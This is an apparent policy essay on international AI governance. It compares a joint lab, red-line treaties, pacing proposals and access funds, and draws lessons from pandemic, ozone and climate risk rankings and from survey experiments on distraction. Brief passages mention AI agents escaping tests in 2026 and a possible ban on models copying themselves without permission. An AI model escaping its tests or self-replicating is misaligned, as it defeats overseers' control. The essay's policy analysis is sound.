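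Money is a serious difficulty for both. CERN spends well under $2 billion a year, while the largest American technology companies spent more than $300 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it for AI. Secrecy is an even bigger problem for the ambitious version. CERN's convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its findings, but a laboratory with the world's most capable AI would have to protect its models from theft, including by its own member states. The laboratory would also give whoever ran it enormous power, and the companies that now lead the field would have to hand over their best work or stop.

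A joint safety laboratory avoids most of this, because research on how to test and control AI doesn't require the world's largest model and is useful to everyone if published. It would still need access to frontier models, which companies might grant more readily to a neutral laboratory than to a foreign government. Europe has come closest to building one. In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, promised to pool AI research as CERN did for physics, and in November 2025 the Commission launched a small pilot called RAISE, which concentrates on AI for science. The more ambitious version was still only a proposal in late 2026.

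### Lines that nobody may cross

A binding red line is a ban in international law. It needs a definition, a duty on states to pass domestic laws, some way to detect violations, and a penalty. Most of the difficulty is in the definition. A ban can cover what people do with AI, such as letting it launch a nuclear weapon, or what AI is able to do, such as copying itself to new computers without permission. A government can comply with the first kind of ban by controlling its own staff. The second kind requires tests, and somebody has to decide whether a model that copies itself in 1 out of 100 attempts violates the ban.

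Two weapons treaties show how much detection matters. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspection agency, which confirmed in 2023 that its members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared. The chemical convention is the better model for AI, although it has not ended chemical weapons, because Syria hid some of its stockpile.

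Sceptics reply that the states most likely to build forbidden AI would refuse to sign or would cheat. This is a good reason not to rely on a ban to stop a determined government. But companies build almost all frontier AI, and a treaty that makes each member punish its own companies for violations would bind them even without international inspections. Engineers and investors would also know which projects have no legal future.

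There is no such treaty, although the 2025 call for red lines set a deadline of the end of 2026. In September 2026 China added loss of control to its AI Safety Governance Framework, a policy document. This made the two governments' lists of AI risks more alike, but they still have not agreed on any red line.

### Slowing down together

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as controlling when developers reach a given level of AI capability, in one country or worldwide. Pacing is more flexible than a ban because governments can slow development while safety work catches up, then let it continue. In June 2026, Anthropic called for an internationally coordinated slowdown or temporary pause, warning that AI might soon improve itself without human oversight, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*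 (2026).

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* followed on 28 July. It was signed by 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that they wanted the tools in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

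In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI laws urged companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. Rivals that agree among themselves to delay products may break competition law, so even a voluntary framework would probably need the government's permission.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His company's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already proposed regular public risk reports, reviews by independent evaluators, and better protection for model weights. The November plan would add evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his plan developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help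 build the next one.

In a hypothetical example, a developer takes four months to build each new model with its predecessor's help. A wait of 60 to 90 days would stretch the cycle to six or seven months, so the developer would finish about two models a year instead of three. If developers spent the wait on tests they should do anyway, the rule would delay them less. But a rival that ignored the rule would gain about one generation a year. If the best published models are 3 to 12 months behind, as the second Singapore Consensus estimated, the leaders could go through one to six such waits before losing their lead.

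Pacing within one country can therefore work for a short time, but a longer slowdown needs other countries to join and a way to check that they comply. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, raised a different objection when he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would write rules that keep out competitors. His suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can afford permanent evaluators more easily than a small one. Applying the rules only above a high level of capability would address most of this concern.

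Scientists have paused dangerous work before. In 1974 biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined genes from different species, and the next year, at Asilomar in California, they replaced it with rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) describes an April 2026 attempt to revive this approach by bringing together AI laboratories, governments and weapons experts. The biologists' task was easier because few had investors waiting for a product and no government thought its military position depended on the experiments. Axios reported that OpenAI paused its own training after the Hugging Face incident, but no government had adopted a pacing rule by early December.

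### Bodies that share access

Three bodies or proposals offer countries some of the skills, data and computing power they lack, each on different terms.

In February 2026, Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI that would aim to raise $3 billion to build basic capacity in developing countries. Its name resembles that of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has collected money from governments and private donors since 2002 and pays for programmes that recipient countries propose. The AI fund would be among the simplest mechanisms to set up because it would need only donors and a small staff. But if the 134 members of the G77 shared $3 billion equally, each would get about $22 million, enough for about 750 advanced chips at $30,000 each, with nothing left for teachers or electricity. The money would go further if countries shared computers in regional centres.

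China's World AI Cooperation Organization has moved faster. China's premier proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. China's partners are mainly from the global South, according to Asia Times (2026). The organisation will probably be headquartered in Shanghai, and Chinese officials present it as a way to deepen cooperation on innovation. It resembles the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China launched a decade earlier after years of complaints that Western countries dominated the World Bank.

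Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, protects the supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Its purpose resembles that of the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries founded after the 1973 oil embargo. Pax Silica had 24 members after its June 2026 summit, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, and its declaration isn't binding. The State Department plans to fund three projects of between $1 million and $50 million each. The first is a system to certify and track shipments of chips and minerals, starting with Panama's ports. Officials designed it to speed up trade, but an inspection agency would also need records of where chips come from and where they go.

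None of the three makes frontier AI safer by itself, and competition between the American and Chinese groups could make a joint agreement harder. Such bodies could be more useful if they followed the model of the nuclear agreements, which promised countries help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for giving up nuclear weapons and accepting inspections. A government that gets computing power from a fund could likewise agree to register its data centres and report incidents. That would give developing countries a reason to want inspections, which they might otherwise see as a burden imposed by rich countries.

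### One body or many?

A central body could set a single definition of an incident and a single testing standard, so companies couldn't seek out the most lenient forum. Small countries also find it easier to send people to one meeting than to ten. At the February discussion on UN diplomacy, participants complained about a growing patchwork of AI rules and warned against duplicating existing forums, according to the United Nations Foundation. They wanted countries to recognise one another's rules where possible, so that a company could meet several countries' requirements with one set of checks.

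A central body would take years to negotiate, however, and each powerful country would try to block the parts it disliked. If it made a mistake, nobody else could correct it. Several smaller bodies can start with whoever is willing, and one can continue if another loses its funding. They are also more likely to notice different dangers. Three institutes that each had an independent 50% chance of catching a dangerous flaw would all miss it only 12.5% of the time, but if they relied on the same faulty test, they would all miss it half the time.

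The nuclear system that people cite as a model for a single strong agency has many parts. The IAEA inspects nuclear facilities, a separate group of supplier countries controls exports, another organisation monitors for test explosions, and the hotline linked only Washington and Moscow. The parts work together because they rely on a few shared definitions, such as how much nuclear material counts as dangerous.

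AI probably needs a similar arrangement. Definitions, chip records and inspections work best within a single body, because someone could hide chips in a gap between two registers. Research, training programmes and funds can stay spread across many organisations, since duplication there wastes some money but does little harm. Testing belongs between the two, with common rules for reporting results and several institutes that choose their own tests.

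### Which proposals work without Washington or Beijing?

| Mechanism | Status in late 2026 | Without the United States | Without China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tests | Network running, no power to block a model | Much weaker, since most leading developers are American | Useful, and already the case |
| Incident channel | Agreed, with no published trigger | Useful between other countries, but not for a US–China crisis | The same |
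| Inspection agency | Proposal | Would miss most computing power | Would miss the second-largest share |
| Joint laboratory | Small European pilot | Possible for safety and science, not at the frontier | Possible |
| Red lines | No treaty | A norm without the leading developers | A norm without the main rival |
| Pacing | Proposals only | Would not slow the leaders | Possible for a short time |
| Access funds and bodies | Two under way, one proposed | Possible | Possible |

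A treaty can have some effect on countries that stay out. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty against landmines, but most other countries did, and for years afterwards production and trade fell sharply. The treaty worked partly because armies had other weapons. A company that thinks frontier AI is worth trillions of dollars will care less about the disapproval of countries that don't build it.

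Other countries have more influence if they act through markets and supply chains. The European Union can bar companies from selling models that have not passed its tests, although a developer could keep its best model out of Europe or use it only internally. In theory, the Netherlands and Taiwan could go further by supplying chip-making machines and chips, respectively, only to customers who accept inspections. The Netherlands already restricts sales of chip-making machines to China, after pressure from Washington. Imposing conditions on American companies would mean confronting the ally that the Netherlands and Taiwan both rely on for defence, and neither has shown any interest in trying.

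## Do high rankings lead to action, and do they draw attention from other problems?

Expert bodies rank risks partly so that governments will act on them, but even a top ranking doesn't guarantee useful action. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, pandemic influenza was ranked as Britain's top civil emergency risk from 2005 until just before Covid-19. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, officials told him that a pandemic had a 3% chance of starting in any year and could kill 750,000 people in a reasonable worst case. Eighteen months later, Britain had no testing and contact tracing system that it could expand quickly.

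The ranking did lead to some planning. Britain had a pandemic strategy from 2011, but the chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that it was outdated, that nobody had properly tested it, and that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", because officials had planned for influenza rather than a coronavirus. Something similar could happen with AI if planners rehearse one well-described cyberattack and then face an accident of another kind.

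### Sixteen reports on pandemics

The international warnings fared similarly. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2020* (2020) came out eight days before the lockdown of Wuhan. Its survey respondents ranked infectious diseases 10th for impact and outside the top ten for likelihood. The Forum itself seems to have been more worried, since it warned in the same report that no country was fully prepared for an epidemic or pandemic. In 2021, the Forum recalled that an earlier edition had described a lethal flu that spread through global travel and disrupted tourism and supply chains.

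Governments had plenty of advice on pandemics. The Independent Panel's *COVID-19* (2021), a review for the World Health Organization (WHO), counted at least 11 high-level panels and commissions since the 2009 flu pandemic. They had written 16 reports, and governments never carried out most of the recommendations. Some of the advice led to action, such as the creation of the WHO's emergencies programme in 2016. Other proposals were adopted in a weaker form. After the Ebola epidemic in west Africa, one panel asked for a high-level UN council on health crises, but the UN eventually got a board that monitors preparedness.

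The Independent Panel attributed this to politics, saying that nobody had assembled a coalition with enough power and momentum to push the reforms through. Cost doesn't explain it well. A commission in 2016 proposed spending an extra $4.5 billion a year on preparedness and estimated that pandemics could cost more than $6 trillion over the century. A hundred years of that spending would come to $450 billion, so preventing about 8% of the losses would cover it.

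Covid-19 changed that only for a while. In 2022, a year after its main report, the Independent Panel found that political focus was already fading. In *No Time to Gamble* (2024), its co-chairs, Clark and Johnson Sirleaf, called the reforms "a package only partly opened". WHO members did adopt a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began.

The O'Neill Institute's *Analysing the COVID-19 Make it the Last Pandemic Report* also faults the Independent Panel's own recommendations for having no means of enforcement.

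### How the ozone treaty kept improving

Ozone high in the atmosphere blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy this ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed a framework convention in Vienna that year and the Montreal Protocol in 1987. GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* calls this the convention-protocol approach, in which countries first agree on broad aims and add binding rules later.

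DeSombre, who studies environmental treaties, notes that the ozone talks began when both the damage and the cost of preventing it were uncertain. When governments agreed in Montreal to halve CFC production by the end of the century, scientists had not yet confirmed that CFCs caused the ozone hole.

The treaty also gave scientists and engineers a permanent role. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* explains that three panels assess the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its cost, and governments can tighten the rules in response. *Governing the Invisible Commons*, by Epstein, Pérez and colleagues, summarises research by Edward Parson that credits this arrangement with much of the treaty's success. The regulated companies helped to assess substitutes for CFCs, so governments learned which uses they could ban next. Each new limit gave companies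 a reason to develop more substitutes, which made the next limit cheaper to meet. By 1990 governments had replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out, and in 1992 they brought the date forward.

Negotiators also had a common unit, ozone-depletion potential, which compares the damage a substance does with the damage from the same weight of a standard CFC. One widely used substitute has a value of 0.055, so about 18 tonnes of it count the same as one tonne of the CFC. Frontier AI has no equivalent unit, which is one reason the research on shared tests matters.

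The ozone layer is recovering, though weather makes any single year an unreliable measure of the trend. WMO (2026) reports that the ozone shortfall over Antarctica peaked at 36.7 million tons in 2025, 27% below the 1990–2010 average. Weather caused a greater loss in 2026, but NOAA (2026) says the long-term recovery is still on track.

Epstein and colleagues agree with earlier studies that the small number of producers, the availability of substitutes and improving science helped. But they identify 26 factors that may have mattered, and a single success can't show which were essential.

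### Why climate was slower

Climate change shows that strong evidence and a high ranking aren't enough to bring emissions down. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change found a "discernible human influence" on the climate in 1995 and called human-caused warming "unequivocal" in 2021. Respondents to the 2020 Davos survey ranked the failure of climate action as the top risk by impact. Yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher in 2024 than in 1990.

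Fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy, whereas CFCs came from a small part of the chemical industry. Cutting carbon emissions therefore affects almost every company and household, and for a long time the alternatives were expensive. Government subsidies and large-scale manufacturing cut the price of solar panels by roughly 90% during the 2010s, and many countries now install them because they are cheap. Expert warnings probably helped by persuading a few governments to pay for solar power before it was competitive.

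### Problems, solutions and political openings

In 1984 the American political scientist John Kingdon proposed an explanation for why governments act on some problems and not others. He described three streams that mostly develop separately. In one, people come to see a situation as a problem. In another, specialists work out possible solutions. In the third, the political mood and the people in power change. A major policy change becomes likely when all three come together in what Kingdon called a policy window, which often opens briefly after a crisis or an election.

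| | Problem | Solution | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pandemics before Covid-19** | Widely accepted, but interest faded between outbreaks | Known and fairly cheap | No strong coalition |
| **Ozone** | A visible hole that scientists measured every year | Substitutes from a few producers | The main producing countries came to support a treaty |
| **Climate** | Firmly established but gradual | Expensive at first, now much cheaper | Powerful industries and many voters faced costs |

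A ranking mainly affects the first stream. It can persuade people that a problem is serious, but it doesn't provide a solution or a majority in parliament. This fits all three cases. Pandemics were first on the British list for 15 years, while the ozone treaty did not depend on a ranking.

Kingdon's account is easier to apply afterwards than in advance, because people usually recognise a policy window only once a policy has been adopted. It still implies that advocates should have a workable proposal ready before a crisis. The SARS epidemic of 2003 quickly brought a decade of talks on new international health rules to a conclusion, according to the Independent Panel, largely because negotiators already had work under way that they could finish.

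### What has AI's high profile changed?

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Big bang, low bar* records that the subject soon reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament. Ursula von der Leyen read the statement to the Parliament that September and proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel. The Bletchley summit followed in November and led to the *International AI Safety Report*.

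These events are the best evidence that expert warnings about AI had an effect. But ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and governments would surely have responded to them in some way even without the warnings.

The British government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023, five weeks before the statement, mainly to build up Britain's own AI capabilities and encourage safe adoption. By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute. The warnings can't have caused the original announcement, but they probably helped to change what the money was for.

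The European Union's AI Act would have existed without high rankings for AI, since the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. Negotiators later added duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The release of ChatGPT made some rules for general-purpose models likely, and the debate about catastrophe may explain why the strictest ones apply to the most capable systems.

AI's place in surveys explains even less of what governments did. AI first had its own entry in the Davos survey in January 2024, two months after the Bletchley summit. It then stayed near the top of the survey's ten-year list while governments dropped "safety" from the names of summits and institutes. Several of the firmest steps in 2026 followed specific events. The United States and China resumed talks after companies released models with advanced hacking skills, and they agreed on an incident channel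 after AI agents had escaped from tests.

In Kingdon's terms, the problem of AI is now widely recognised and there is sometimes an opening to act, but solutions are the weakest part. The UN Scientific Panel found little evidence about which rules work, and nobody has a substitute that offers the benefits of frontier AI without the danger. Like CFCs, frontier AI has few producers, so a treaty would need to change the behaviour of only a few companies. But those companies expect enormous profits from it and, unlike CFC makers, have no replacement to sell.

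So far, governments have set up panels, institutes and dialogues, which are cheap and offend few people, and have put off binding limits. This is likely to continue. Expert attention contributed a fair amount to the creation of these bodies and talks, but had little to do with the lack of binding limits.

### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Many critics think this attention has done damage. A *Nature* editorial in June 2023 told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes its statement that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". At the time of that autumn's summit, where guests could discuss a hypothetical superintelligence, people were already losing jobs or benefits, or being denied fair trials, because of faulty software.

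The objection is strongest when it concerns institutions. A minister can take only a few bills through parliament each year, and a regulator has a limited number of investigators. If warnings about the future take up that capacity, companies face less scrutiny for what their products do now, which may benefit them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues arguing that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

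The criticism that high rankings draw attention from other problems also comes from the global South. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accuses wealthy countries of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". On this view, people in rich countries choose which fears count as global.

Concern about AI could also draw attention from other global risks. One critic quoted in the *Washington Post* said that people worried about AI obsess "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others". How much any diversion matters depends partly on how likely the catastrophe is. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) re-examines two prominent predictions of AI doom and points out that both rely on the same three steps: an intelligence explosion, then superintelligence, then lethal misalignment. A reader who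 thinks one of those steps is very unlikely will object to even a small diversion of effort.

### What did the survey experiments find?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe make ordinary people care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

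Some participants saw five news headlines about AI catastrophe, with short introductions. Others saw five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

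The table gives the effect of the catastrophe headlines, in points on each scale.

| Rating | Scale | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28 | Not measured | +0.25 |
| AI could cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12, not significant |
| Present harms are likely | 1–10 | Not measured | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
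| Present harms would have a large impact | 1–10 | Not measured | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. Participants considered present harms more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. The only sign of distraction was the drop of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. It did not reappear in the third study, whose figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a large drop is unlikely.

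The study is good evidence against a simple claim about public opinion, but *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in citing it as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Participants read a few headlines once and answered immediately, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage. Participants could also rate every risk highly, because raising one rating didn't require lowering another.

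Officials, however, have limited staff to divide among problems. Suppose a regulator has 40 investigators working on discrimination and fraud by AI systems, and it moves ten of them to frontier models. All 40 may care about discrimination as much as before, but the agency now has a quarter fewer people working on it. An opinion survey would miss this change. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* likewise concludes that the experiments do not settle what happens to agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

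### What happened to budgets and agendas?

The evidence from institutions is limited and mixed. The £100 million for the British taskforce was large by the standards of AI policy, but it was about 0.5% of the roughly £20 billion that the government planned to spend on research in 2024–25, so it can't have taken much from health or climate research.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report on the safety tests of their most powerful models. One of its eight policy sections covered safety and security, while others covered workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. Concern about powerful models thus seems to have helped produce an order that also addressed present harms. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025.

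The best evidence for the critics comes from Britain. When the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Critics had predicted this kind of decision, in which an organisation that owed much to warnings of catastrophe would set aside a well-documented harm such as bias. However, politics in Washington may have influenced the change more than fear of extinction did, and specialisation can be sensible if another body takes over the neglected work.

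International agendas give less support to the complaint that warnings about frontier AI are crowding out everything else. Safety had one of seven working groups at the New Delhi summit, and the four areas of agreement in Geneva included children's rights but not catastrophe. AI also did not push the environment down the short-term list in the World Economic Forum's Davos survey. Extreme weather fell from 1st in 2022 to 4th in 2026 over the two-year horizon, but AI was only 30th on the 2026 list, and economic conflict between countries was first.

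Some work also addresses both AI's present harms and its catastrophic risks. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's harms can make later disasters more likely or worse. For example, if AI-generated falsehoods destroy trust in public health advice, a pandemic will kill more people. A law that requires developers to report accidents can reveal both a biased hiring tool and an agent that ignores instructions. The overlap is limited, since an expert in discrimination law can't do much about AI-designed pathogens. Someone who loses a home through a biased decision also deserves help whether or not the harm affects humanity's survival.

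Researchers could test whether frontier AI distracts agencies from other problems by tracking agencies that took it on alongside similar ones that didn't. If the first group then opened fewer cases on discrimination, fraud and unsafe products, the critics would be largely right. If both kinds of work grew, their objection would be much weaker. Until someone does this, it's reasonable to think that distraction is a real danger inside small AI agencies but a minor one for public opinion or for global risks as a whole.

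### Is AI ranked too low because people follow the news?

People who are very worried about AI suspect the opposite, that broad surveys rank it too low because respondents name whatever has recently been in the news. The record on infectious disease supports this suspicion.

| Davos report | Place of infectious disease, by impact | Recent events |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 and 2008 | Top five | Bird flu scare |
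| 2015 | 2nd | Ebola in west Africa |
| January 2020 | 10th | No comparable global alarm |
| 2021 | 1st | Covid-19 |

Knutson's *The World Economic Forum on Pandemic Alert* (2020) gives the early rankings. StrategicRISK's *The COVID-19 pandemic shows we must reduce our blind spots to risk* counts only 2015 as a top-five year, probably because the earlier lists used the term "pandemics". Down To Earth's *Infectious diseases bigger global threat than climate change* (2021) reports the jump to first place.

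These rankings are for impact, meaning how bad an outbreak would be if it happened. A period without an outbreak might reasonably make people think one is less likely, but it gives them little reason to think one would be less deadly. The changes in rank therefore look more like changes in what people were thinking about than changes in the evidence. Børge Brende, then the Forum's president, made a similar point in March 2020, writing that people often see "readily perceptible" risks as the most threatening.

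AI may have ranked too low in the latest survey because respondents answered before the escapes and break-ins of 2026. But respondents' attention to the news can also push a risk too high. Nobody knows what AI's correct rank would have been, and a low rank can be right even if respondents chose it for a poor reason.

The January 2027 edition will partly test the complaint that rankings follow news coverage. A big rise for AI over the two-year horizon would fit that complaint, but it would also fit a sensible response to new evidence. Later editions would be more informative, because if AI fell in the ranking after a year with little news about it, while its capabilities kept growing and safeguards didn't improve, news coverage would be the better explanation.

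### Do rankings just reflect who was invited?

A third complaint is that the choice of respondents may skew the results of both broad surveys and AI panels. The Davos network contains many executives and few AI researchers, while people who join a panel on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Each side can use this complaint to dismiss results it dislikes, so it also needs to be tested.

When the LEAP panel asked different groups the same question about smaller AI disasters, the public's median probability was only about half that of the experts or the superforecasters, so the choice of group matters. But that question was only about AI and doesn't show how each group would rank it against other risks. To explain the gap between the rankings, someone would have to give the Davos list of 33 risks to AI specialists, epidemiologists and climate scientists, with the same wording in the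 same month. If each profession put its own subject first, the choice of respondents would explain much of the gap. It would explain much less if most of them put AI in roughly the same place.
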